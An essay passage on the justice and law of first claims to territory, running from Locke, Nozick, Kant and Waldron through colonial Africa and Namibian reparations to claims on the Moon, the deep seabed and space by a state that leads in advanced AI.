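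The Pacific atoll of Clipperton was uninhabited when a French lieutenant arrived. But "unowned" can mean that a place belongs to nobody or that it belongs to everybody, and Locke started from common ownership. If mankind holds the island in common, the first visitor owes the others something for excluding them.

Locke's approach leaves unclear how much use is enough. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who broadly defended that approach, mocked the idea of mixing labour in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has foolishly wasted the juice. He thought that someone who fences a territory would presumably own only the fence and the ground beneath it. On that view, the Association's scattered stations on the Congo could at most have made Leopold the owner of some clearings. Labour cannot explain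 France's title to Clipperton either, because France did almost nothing with the island for 39 years.

Locke's argument also supports only a right to own land, whereas a state that claims territory needs a right to govern the people there. Owning a field gives a farmer no authority to tax or judge the neighbours. A European could have bought land fairly from a Congolese village, and his government would still have needed some other justification for ruling the village.

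### Leaving others no worse off

Taken literally, Locke's proviso may rule out all ownership of land, as Nozick explained. Once land is scarce, the last person to take a plot leaves too little for the next person, so the proviso forbids taking it. But then the person before also left too little, because taking that earlier plot left no one else free to take one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier plot, including the first.

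Nozick therefore weakened the condition. He held that a person may take something if others can still live as well as they could when everyone was free to use it, even if they can no longer take some for themselves. He thought most private property meets this condition because owners make land more productive and others benefit. But nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like. A researcher who makes a new drug from common ingredients may refuse to sell it, because nobody would have had the drug without the researcher.

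Colonial rule in Africa did not meet even this weaker condition. Africans did not have to give up self-government to get the railways and medicine that defenders of colonial rule pointed to. Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia granted a concession in 1894 for a railway to the coast, and a French company built it while Ethiopia stayed independent.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist critic of Nozick, objected that Nozick compares taking land only with leaving it in common use. Somebody else might have managed the land better, or everyone might have owned it jointly and voted on its use. A first taker can pass Nozick's test and still leave others far worse off than they would have been under those arrangements. The objection seems right, and it matters most when the land is valuable and the first taker's main merit was speed.

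Sometimes only one party can reach a resource, such as a deep-seabed ore deposit that only one company has the machines to mine. This case looks like that of Nozick's drug researcher, since the others lose nothing they could have had. But the company did not make the ore, and the others may later become able to mine it. Claims in space raise the same problem.

In the earlier example of a race for territory, a claimant that can occupy the territory at a cost of 40 moves in year 23, while a rival with a cost of 100 would do best to wait until year 54. The rival has no good use for the territory during those 31 years, so it loses nothing while the claimant holds it. But permanent ownership also takes away the rival's chance to occupy the territory in year 54, which was worth about 10 to it at the start. Nozick's condition does not count that loss, though Locke's wording, "enough, and as good",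 suggests that it should count. The claimant could meet the objection by owning only the ore it extracts, or by holding the deposit for a fixed term.

### Kant's provisional ownership

Kant saw a problem that labouring on land does not solve. Someone who claims a field tries to impose a duty on everyone else to keep off it, including people who never agreed and may never have heard of the claimant. Kant thought that one person could not create such a duty alone, and that only laws made in the name of everyone could.

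Kant thought that people may take land before there is a government, because they need to use it, but that the first taker holds it only *provisionally*. Others should respect the holding if the taker is willing to join them under a common legal order that can confirm it. The holding becomes conclusive only under such an order, and Kant added that it stays provisional to some degree until the order covers the whole human race.

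Kant also thought that a provisional claim to land extends only as far as the claimant can defend it. This resembles effective occupation, but Kant used control to limit a claim that still needed everyone's approval, while the colonial powers in Africa used it as proof of title.

The Berlin Conference created a kind of common legal order among fourteen governments, which could help settle what they owed each other but not what Africans owed them. The Clipperton case fits Kant's standard better. France and Mexico submitted their dispute to an arbitrator and kept to the result, which is roughly what Kant asked of a first taker. Britain refused arbitration with Portugal in 1890. The sole company on the seabed has the least reason to submit to anyone, since nobody can take the ore from it. On Kant's view, it may mine only if it accepts that a later agreement could reduce its share.

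No world legal order exists, so critics can reply that under Kant's theory every country's title is still provisional, even France's title to Paris. Kant would have accepted that. His theory is therefore better for guiding claimants' conduct than for ranking old titles.

### What gives a people a right to its territory

If European claims were illegitimate only because Europeans arrived late, the claims of many Africans they dispossessed would be illegitimate too. The founders of the Sokoto caliphate conquered Hausa kingdoms in the early nineteenth century, and the Herero moved into what is now Namibia, where the San had already lived for a long time.

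In *Boundaries of Authority* (2016), A. John Simmons follows Locke in arguing that individuals own land and that a state's rightful territory is the land of the people who have consented to the state. He admits that few existing states meet this standard. Kasson had asked the delegates at Berlin to adopt a similar one, though he wanted the consent of a country's inhabitants rather than of each landowner.

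Anna Stilz argues in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that people have a right to remain where they have built their lives, provided they did not wrongfully drive others out to get there. Their homes, work, friendships and places of worship depend on staying. A state may govern them if it protects their basic rights and they can reasonably regard it as their own. The Herero of 1884 had such a right to remain, no matter how recently their ancestors had arrived. German rule met neither condition, and even an orderly, well-meaning colonial government would not have met the second.

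Stilz's account fits the African record better, because it explains what was wrong with colonial rule without requiring us to establish first who arrived when. But it has the awkward consequence that, although settlers who seize land gain no right to stay, their children, who seized nothing and know no other home, may well gain one.

### Waldron's waterholes

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, defended a general form of this idea in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992). He imagined several groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole while its own is still full, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the neighbour's. The owners would now have to share with anyone who needed water, including the intruders, who therefore gain a right to drink there even though they first came wrongfully.

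Waldron calls the old injustice "superseded" because circumstances have changed. The passage of time matters only because it allows such changes to happen. If the rains return and the other waterholes fill, the intruders should presumably go home.

Harrison (2021) explains in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron applied his supersession thesis to land that white settlers took in North America, Australia and New Zealand, especially land taken from the Maori. Millions of people now live in New Zealand, and nearly all were born after the worst takings. A fair division among everyone there today might leave much of the land with its current owners. Patton replies in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron proves only that this could happen in limited circumstances, and doubts that Australia meets them.

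One worry about Waldron's thesis is that it gives wrongdoers a reason to delay returning land, because the claim against them can weaken while they keep it. Waldron acknowledged this incentive, but the problem is worse than his waterhole example suggests. Nobody in the example causes the drought, whereas a colonial government can send settlers and later cite their grandchildren's presence as the changed circumstance.

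Harrison's remedy is to separate *restitution*, giving back the thing taken, from *reparation*, making up for the wrong. New circumstances may end a claim to the land itself, but the claim to reparation remains. A government that delays would then keep the land but still owe the debt. This removes much of the reward for delay, but the size of the debt is very uncertain. A loss of 100 in 1904 grows to about 340 by 2026 at 1 per cent annual interest and to about 3,700 at 3 per cent. Waldron had a related doubt about full compensation, because nobody knows what the owners would have done with their land if they had kept it.

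Another objection is that the thesis fails where the injustice continues. Waldron largely agrees, since supersession requires that today's distribution be just. According to official figures, white farmers still owned about 70 per cent of Namibia's commercial farmland in 2018. In that case, the waterhole story supports sharing the land rather than leaving it with its present owners. Simmons argues that people whose ancestors lost land can still claim a fair share, with as much of it as possible coming from the land they lost. This seems a reasonable way to account for both the old wrong and present needs.

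Meyer and Waligore, in *Superseding historical injustice*, draw attention to Waldron's later, less studied work on whether sovereignty can be superseded. In Africa, the supersession thesis works well for borders but badly for colonial rule. Generations have grown up inside the borders, and many Africans now feel attached to the countries those borders created. Foreign rule gained no similar attachment while it lasted, and Africans never came to need a government in Berlin or Brussels the way the intruders in Waldron's example needed water.

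### Germany and Namibia since 2021

One practical dispute over reparation is between Namibia and Germany. In October 2006 Namibia's parliament unanimously called on Germany to acknowledge the genocide of 1904–08, apologise and pay reparations. Talks began in 2015, and on 15 May 2021 envoys of the two governments initialled a joint declaration. Germany acknowledged in the declaration that the atrocities "from today's perspective, would be called genocide", and accepted a moral, historical and political obligation to apologise. It offered €1.1 billion over thirty years for development and reconciliation projects, and both governments agreed that this would settle the financial side.

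In *Reconciliation Without Reparation*, Talmon (2023) points out that Germany spent about the same amount on development aid in Namibia in the thirty years after independence. He reads the words "from today's perspective" as a victory for Germany. Namibia had wanted Germany to admit genocide in the legal sense and pay compensation.

Germany gives its legal ground for refusing reparations in a *Note Verbale* (2023) from its Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva, replying to UN experts. It argues that a state owes reparation only for breaking an obligation that bound it at the time. The Genocide Convention dates from 1948 and does not apply retroactively, so Germany denies legal responsibility for the killings, though it accepts moral responsibility.

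Germany's position on the Convention is strong, but it does not answer every possible claim. The Herero leader Maharero signed a treaty of protection with Germany in October 1885, and one can ask whether Germany broke its promise, as van der Linden asks of colonial treaties generally. Germany could answer that the Herero took up arms first, and that under Huber's Palmas award such agreements were not treaties. The first answer is a poor excuse for destroying a people, and the second has the weaknesses that Al-Khasawneh identified.

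Descendants of the victims also object to who did the negotiating. Two associations, the Ovaherero Traditional Authority and the Nama Traditional Leaders Association, refused to take part under the Namibian government's arrangements and sued Germany in New York in January 2017. American courts dismissed the case without deciding whether Germany owed reparations. Germany replies that only Namibia's elected government can represent Namibians internationally, and that Namibia's delegation included five representatives of the affected communities. Talmon thinks that dealing directly with the communities against Namibia's will would have broken international law. He is probably right about present law, but the contrast with the 1880s is uncomfortable, because German agents then treated a chief's signature as enough to acquire territory.

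In October 2026, leaders of both associations sat in the gallery of the Bundestag, the German parliament, during a debate on two opposition motions about the genocide. DW's *A century after Namibia genocide, Germany is still struggling* (2026) reports that the Nama leader, Frederick, asked for an unconditional apology, and that his family is still waiting for the remains of an ancestor who died in the Shark Island camp. The centre-right CDU rejected reparations, according to HEIST's *Namibia Genocide Debate in the Bundestag* (2026), and parliament sent both motions to committee.

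Namibia's vice-president, Lucia Witbooi, told a meeting of chiefs on 30 November 2026 that the agreement had reached its "final mile". Windhoek Observer's *Namibia to invite German president to apologise for genocide in parliament* reports that Namibia has negotiated the payment period down from 30 years to 23, with reviews that could add money, and has secured the inclusion of descendants living abroad. If the total is still €1.1 billion in equal yearly payments, the shorter period raises its present value from about €720 million to about €790 million at 3 per cent interest. Namibia's parliament must endorse the text before the German president comes to apologise.

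A chiefs' assembly has petitioned the Speaker to halt any vote until public hearings are held, and an opposition leader and several traditional authorities are challenging the declaration in the High Court. *Push to fast-track N$20bn genocide deal* (van der Walt, 2026) reported in November that other community representatives want it signed soon. On 3 December the two governments were still in what the Namibian government called the concluding technical and legal phase, according to *Genocide deal enters 'final stretch'* (Namibian Sun, 2026).

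### The African Union's campaign

The African Union made reparations its theme for 2025 and then extended the theme to the decade from 2026 to 2035. The campaign covers slavery, colonialism, apartheid and genocide. In June 2026 the Union and the reparations commission of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a plan that calls for financial compensation, debt relief, a global reparations fund and the return of cultural objects, according to Human Events' *African, Caribbean countries call for reparations over transatlantic slave trade* (2026). These are claims to reparation in Harrison's sense, and a government could meet all of them without changing any borders.

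Some people of African descent abroad doubt that the African Union has the right to negotiate for them. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can the AU's Reparations Agenda Speak for All Afro-Descendants?* (2026) describes groups in the United States and Europe that fear having a secondary role in a process run by states. The Ovaherero and Nama associations have much the same complaint about the Namibian government.

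Ghana led the campaign's largest diplomatic success. On 25 March 2026 the United Nations General Assembly declared the trafficking of enslaved Africans the gravest crime against humanity and called for reparations. The vote was 123 to 3, with 52 abstentions (Lederer 2026), and the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against.

Britain would not vote for the resolution either. In *UK Explanation of Vote*, its envoy, Kariuki, relied on intertemporal law to argue that states owe no reparation for acts that were lawful when they committed them, and that pointing to "continuing harms" does not change this. He was speaking about slavery, but Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that governments use the same defence for colonial crimes.

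The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, a body of eighteen independent experts, answered that defence in August 2026 in its *General recommendation No. 40 on reparatory justice*. It cites African legal traditions in which "a crime does not rot", meaning that a wrong remains a present wrong until somebody repairs it. This is nearly the opposite of Waldron's view. The committee's legal argument is more cautious. It concedes that the lasting effects of a finished act are not in themselves a continuing breach, and relies mainly on states' current duties, under the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, to end inequalities that slavery and colonialism left behind.

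This avoids the problem of retroactive law, and it is more convincing than the committee's suggestion that today's absolute bans on slavery and racial discrimination undermine the old defence. The recommendation is not binding, though allAfrica's *UN Committee Presents Legal Case for Broad Slavery Reparations* (2026) reports that courts could use it to interpret the convention. It may do less for Africans than for people of African descent in Europe and the Americas, because the convention requires a state to provide remedies to everyone within its jurisdiction, and a Herero farmer in Namibia is not normally within Germany's.

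## What a first mover with advanced AI could claim, and under what law

The disputes over reparations concern land that Europeans took more than a century ago. Some researchers expect advanced AI to start another race for unclaimed resources, mostly in space, where a claimant would displace nobody.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while that of AI systems grows at least 25-fold, because developers keep making models more efficient and buying more chips. AI's faster growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI does about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

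They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take a 600-fold rise in research effort, or perhaps 10,000-fold if slow experiments and scarce equipment hold scientists up. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In 2025 they thought AI would probably match human researchers within ten or twenty years, but by November 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

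Faster research would then change industry. Factories need workers today, so adding machines without adding workers eventually stops raising output. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled work, factories could build more factories without needing many more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even months, and possibly faster later.

A technological lead normally fades as others copy the technology, but a country can use the lead to take something that lasts. Russia, for example, expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and it remains powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country or company could arguably gain a similar advantage without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Its claim might therefore meet Nozick's condition for taking unowned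 things, though Cohen's objection would still apply.

The prize would be enormous, because almost all of the Sun's energy goes unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse put Earth's share of the Sun's output at around two-billionths, which seems to be a slip, since Earth's size and distance from the Sun give about one part in 2.2 billion. The correction slightly strengthens their argument, because it makes the unused share even larger.

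Beyond the solar system, they count about 10 billion galaxies that humanity could reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output (about 14 seconds by the standard formula). This covers only acceleration, and a probe would also have to slow down on arrival. At that speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most of the galaxies in 30 billion years.

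They also write that star systems "appear to be defence-dominant", meaning that whoever settles one first could hold it fairly easily. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. This claim matters because a first mover that could lose a system to the next arrival would gain much less by hurrying. It also has the least evidence of any part of the argument, since nobody has fought over a star system or built weapons to do so.

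### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without fighting or breaking any international norm.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects the larger economy to pull ahead instead, because a country could spend its output on AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. He uses the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth, so a country's growth rate is proportional to its output.

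Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, do not trade or copy each other, and have a *k* of 1/600. The larger initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the smaller at 6.7 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so something must slow its growth before then. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

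Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow without trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To avoid this, a leader needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

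No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but a leader might accept this if its economy could recover within weeks. Allies might also worry about the precedent. If 51 equal partners can leave another 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. This does not worry Davidson much, because a shared ideology or a single government could hold the winners together.

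He takes copying more seriously. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader worked hard to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To stop them, the leading government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, where most of the world's factories are. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets. This reply works better for espionage than for trade, because a customer can still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

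Davidson is more cautious about space than MacAskill and Moorhouse. A country with 60 per cent of the world economy might take only 60 per cent of the solar system, which would leave its share unchanged. It could take nearly everything only if arriving first let it shut the others out, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. Even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent, though. A country that had reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology would expect others to catch up once technology stopped improving, but they could not do so if it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy.

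A single company would find this harder. It would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, before a rival matched its AI. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He thinks a company's success is unlikely but plausible, and in a later note he judged it somewhat more plausible.

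### The rule against owning the Moon

The main law on claims in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China, Russia and more than a hundred other states. Under the rule of *non-appropriation* in Article II, no state may appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation", by a claim of sovereignty or by any other means (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*).

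Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out effective occupation, the basis for title that the Berlin Conference made famous. A state could run a lunar base effectively for a century and still have no title to the land beneath it. For the same reason, the Moon is not terra nullius. Under Article I, every state is free to use the Moon and to access all areas of it.

Governments still invoke Article II against one another. Colombia, which has long claimed the part of the geostationary orbit above its territory, declared its understanding that nothing in the treaty contradicts the rights it claims. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Germany answered that the declaration had no effect on Colombia's obligations and quoted Article II in full.

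The word "national" in Article II is a poor basis for arguing, as some writers have, that private companies are free to claim land. Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. A company would also need a government to enforce its title, and by enforcing it, that government would assert an authority over the land that Article II denies it.

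A more practical weakness of the Outer Space Treaty is that Article XVI lets a state withdraw on one year's notice. Many lawyers think non-appropriation has become customary law, which would bind a state even after it withdrew, but no court has decided the question. The legal risk might not deter a country that expects to control most of the solar system's energy.

### Who owns what a machine digs up?

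The Outer Space Treaty does not specify who owns ore once somebody has removed it from the ground. In 2015 the United States Congress passed a law allowing American citizens to own, use and sell resources they recover from asteroids or the Moon. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

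Jim Bridenstine, who ran NASA from 2018 to 2021, compared this to fishing, since a crew can own the tuna it catches without owning the ocean. The comparison supports the legal distinction between a place and what someone takes from it. But tuna breed and move around, while a company that removes the ice from a lunar crater leaves none for the next visitor. The miner is more like Lueck's hunter and has the same reason to take too much.

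Opponents reply that if using the Moon cannot make it anyone's property, removing it piece by piece should not either. The 1979 Moon Agreement comes close to this view. Its parties declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, denied that anyone could own resources still in place, and promised to set up an international regime to govern mining when it was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them. The agreement is therefore little evidence of what the major powers have accepted, except that it shows they could have accepted a stricter rule and did not.

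In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories affirmed that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation under the Outer Space Treaty. The Accords are not legally binding, but more than fifty states had signed by mid-2025, and lawyers can cite the actions and agreements of a treaty's parties as evidence of its meaning. Governments' later practice clarified the Berlin rule in much the same way.

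China and Russia have not signed the Accords. Their dispute with the United States is largely about who writes the rules. Both say states should settle them at the United Nations, and Russia in particular has criticised the American approach. Neither seems to consider all extraction unlawful, since both have brought lunar samples back to Earth and kept them.

The United Nations committee on outer space set up a working group in 2021 to draft an initial set of recommended principles on space resources, under a plan of work that runs to 2027. The committee decides by consensus, so any major power can block a text it dislikes. Even if adopted, the principles would not bind anyone.

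### Safety zones compared with the Berlin rule

The Artemis Accords allow something that looks rather like a territorial claim. A state working on the Moon can announce a *safety zone*, an area where others should coordinate with it before operating, so that neither side damages the other's equipment. The zones have a good engineering reason, since a landing spacecraft throws up dust fast enough to harm machinery far away.

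| | Articles 34 and 35 at Berlin | Safety zone under the Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To the other signatories, when a power takes possession | To the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General, when a zone begins, changes or ends |
| Presence | Enough authority to protect existing rights, except in a protectorate | An operation that others could disturb |
| Exclusion | The claimant governs and can keep rivals out | Others coordinate first but keep their right of access |
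| Duration | No limit | Until the operation ends |
| Recognition | Other powers may refuse it | Signatories promise to respect reasonable zones; other states have made no such promise |

On paper, the differences in exclusion and duration are large, and a safety zone gives its holder no title. The zone's size must also reflect the operation, so a state could not build one small station and declare a zone over the hinterland.

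In practice, the gap could be narrower. An operation can last for decades, and the most useful places on the Moon are small, such as the few ridges near the south pole that get sunlight almost all the time. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out that someone could lay a long wire along such a ridge as a radio telescope and then object to any visitor who might disturb it. The operator would then have the ridge to itself without owning it.

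Advanced AI would make this easier. The Accords require a real operation, which is stricter than Berlin's condition for protectorates, but if robots could build and run small stations cheaply, a leading state could meet that requirement at hundreds of sites at once. Neither the Berlin Act nor the Accords provided a judge to decide whether a presence was genuine.

American officials already worry that a rival will do something like this. In a directive of 31 July 2025, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered work on a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor for the Moon, ready to launch by 2030. China and Russia were planning one of their own for the mid-2030s. Duffy warned that the first country to put a reactor there could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder American plans.

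A true keep-out zone would conflict with the right of access in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. Article XII also requires states to open their lunar stations to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But a reactor is dangerous to approach, so its operator would have a legitimate reason to keep people away, and the dispute would be over how far. Duffy's warning shows that at least one senior official expected presence to bring control, even though Article II bars national appropriation. It also gives China and Russia the same reason to hurry.

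Critics of space mining compare it to colonialism more often than to the Berlin Conference. In April 2020, after President Trump signed an order supporting the recovery of space resources, Sergei Saveliev of the Russian space agency warned that countries had seized territory for their own benefit before, and that everyone remembered the result. Supporters answer that the Moon has no inhabitants and that they claim no sovereignty there. The absence of inhabitants removes the worst wrong of the partition of Africa, but the first arrivals could still restrict latecomers' access under rules the latecomers had little part in writing.

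### A seabed licence outside the common system

The same argument about places and minerals is being tested in practice on the Pacific seabed. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, named partly after the atoll that France won in 1931, lies between Mexico and Hawaii. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover much of its floor.

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the international seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind, and no state may claim sovereignty over any part of them. The International Seabed Authority issues exploration contracts and would also issue any mining contracts. Its rules limit the advantage of arriving first. A company sponsored by a rich country normally had to survey two sites of equal value, and the Authority reserved one for developing countries and its own planned mining body, the Enterprise.

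The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law allows its ocean agency, NOAA, to license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. In that law, Congress disclaimed any sovereignty there, in much the same words it used for asteroids 35 years later. In 1984 the United States and seven other industrial countries agreed not to license mining at sites another had already licensed, but the other seven have since joined the convention.

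The American licensing system was largely dormant until 24 April 2025, when Trump signed an order to speed up permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary within days. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) explains that the application covers many of the areas where two of its other subsidiaries already hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In July 2026 the Authority's council extended one of those contracts for five years. The company is therefore keeping a claim under both systems, much as Umtasa dealt with both the British and the Portuguese, but the company is in a far stronger position than he was.

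Other companies have followed. By October 2026, companies had sought or received rights under American law to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half the size of what the international community had already set aside for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, while the Authority had taken 25 years to issue its exploration contracts. Some American applicants want the same areas. Delegates complained that the areas sought also overlap with those reserved for the Enterprise by about 80,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Czech Republic, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

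Other governments criticised the company's application at the Authority's meeting in July 2025 (Inside Climate News, *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*). The council asked its legal commission to "pay specific attention" to contractors that might be breaking the rules. Bottollier-Depois (2025), in *Deep sea mining firm TMC gets veiled warning from global body*, took this request as aimed at The Metals Company. Two of the firm's subsidiaries challenged the resulting inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process.

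At the 2026 meetings, France and Spain argued that any mining outside the Authority's control would be unlawful. Russia accused the United States of threatening the common heritage principle, and China wanted judges to say whether a state outside the convention breaks international law by acting alone. The American representatives replied that their government had so far only announced that it had received applications and had not approved any.

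The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, proposed asking the tribunal whether non-appropriation of the seabed has become customary law, which would bind the United States too, and whether members must refuse to recognise rights over minerals that a company has already brought up. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports broad support for seeking an opinion but no consensus on the questions or the timing. Members agreed to keep working on draft questions. Nearly everyone in the room rejected the legal position of the company that wants to start mining, but their response has been fairly slow.

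The Authority's critics also have a good argument about delay. It has been working on mining rules since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines, and its council will not resume negotiations until March 2027. A company that explored in good faith still has no lawful way to mine under the common system. Forty-six countries, including members of the Authority, support a moratorium or a pause, mainly because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed. The delay may justify a complaint against the Authority, but it does not give one state the right to license mining of common property.

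In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent serious pollution and to assess the environmental effects of mining before it begins, even though the country never joined the convention. These obligations apply regardless of who owns the minerals. The clouds of sediment that mining machines stir up will drift beyond the licensed area. Mathlouthi also describes the United States as having begun to license commercial mining, but that description was premature for The Metals Company's application.

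NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application as ready to proceed, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on both exploration and mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). An American permit would keep other American companies off the site, but it would not oblige French or Chinese ships to stay away or foreign buyers to accept that the company had the right to sell the metal.

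## Whether such claims would be accepted: the African record applied

A first mover in space, like the holder of an American seabed permit, could not oblige other governments to respect its claim. For them to accept it, and go on accepting it, four things need to be true:

1. The first mover can take and hold what others cannot.
2. Its rivals would rather recognise the claim than fight over it.
3. No excluded party later gains the power and the standing to reverse it.
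4. Later law upholds it.

In Africa the colonial powers could take territory, their rivals mostly recognised what they took, and courts later upheld most of the borders. The powers lost their colonies anyway, because the people they had excluded became able to remove them.

An argument that needs four things to be true is weaker than it looks. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41 per cent. They are not really independent, though, since a first mover strong enough to hold most of the solar system could also discourage challengers and influence the law.

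### Can a first mover take and hold it?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies, one with a head start in AI of three months to two years. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In about a fifth, the gap tended to close, as copying and catch-up investment reduced the lead. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

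Nobody has good data on most of the assumptions, so Sytsma drew each one at random from a deliberately wide range. The resulting figures are therefore not real-world odds. In 96 per cent of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, better AI sped up the development of still better AI. Anyone who doubts that this will happen would expect far fewer runaway leads.

Whoever leads in income must also turn that lead into control of places. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concern that the first country to reach the Moon could keep others from establishing themselves there, despite the treaty ban. A more drastic method would be to stop rivals from leaving Earth at all. *Could space debris block access to outer space* examines doing this by filling orbits with debris and concludes that the idea matters much less than it first seemed, though other ways of blocking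 launches might work better.

The main objection is that other countries would copy the leader. Davidson expects AI systems from the leading country to direct workers in factories abroad, in Germany for example, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside that country. Those factories would then make the first advanced robots, and each generation of robots would build the next in the same place. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. That is a large condition because it depends on what rivals decide to do.

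### Would rivals recognise the claim or fight it?

The African record gives this part of the argument its best support. European states took no colonial territory from one another by force for a century, and they settled even quarrels that began by accident. Goettlich thinks that local officers probably launched the Russian attack near Panjdeh in 1885 without orders. The head of the boundary commission later argued that a marked frontier would make such accidents less dangerous, because peace would no longer depend on any ambitious officer who happened to be there. Automated mining machines could start similar quarrels, since they might run into a rival's machines millions of kilometres from anyone with the authority to stop them.

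But the colonial powers' survival was not usually at stake. France could give up Fashoda and remain a great power. A country that lets a rival take most of the solar system's energy may never be safe from that rival again, and Davidson notes that other countries might foresee this.

Suppose the resources are worth 100 and each side would lose 20 by going to war. Today the follower has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20). Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. In five years, the leader will be strong enough to win 95 times out of 100. A war would then be worth −15 to the follower (5 minus 20), so the leader could break the agreement and leave the follower with nothing. If the follower expects this, and would gain little from its share in the meantime, it does better to fight now.

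Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the deal, but the stronger side cannot prove that it will keep its word. The leader could help by letting the follower take physical possession of its share early, while the two are still nearly equal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems favour defenders. If so, the follower could then protect what it had there. Defenders are less certain to have the advantage close to the Sun, where one country's solar panels could shade another's.

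The colonial powers' restraint also applied only among states that regarded each other as civilised, and it did not protect the Ottoman Empire. A first mover with a very large lead might have no equals, in which case this kind of restraint would not apply.

### Who could reverse the claim later?

A first mover in space would have no conquered people to govern, and it was conquered people who did the most to end colonial rule. Machines would also make the claim cheaper to hold, and they would not tire of a war as Portugal's officers did. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them, but a ruler with an obedient automated army and civil service would not need such supporters.

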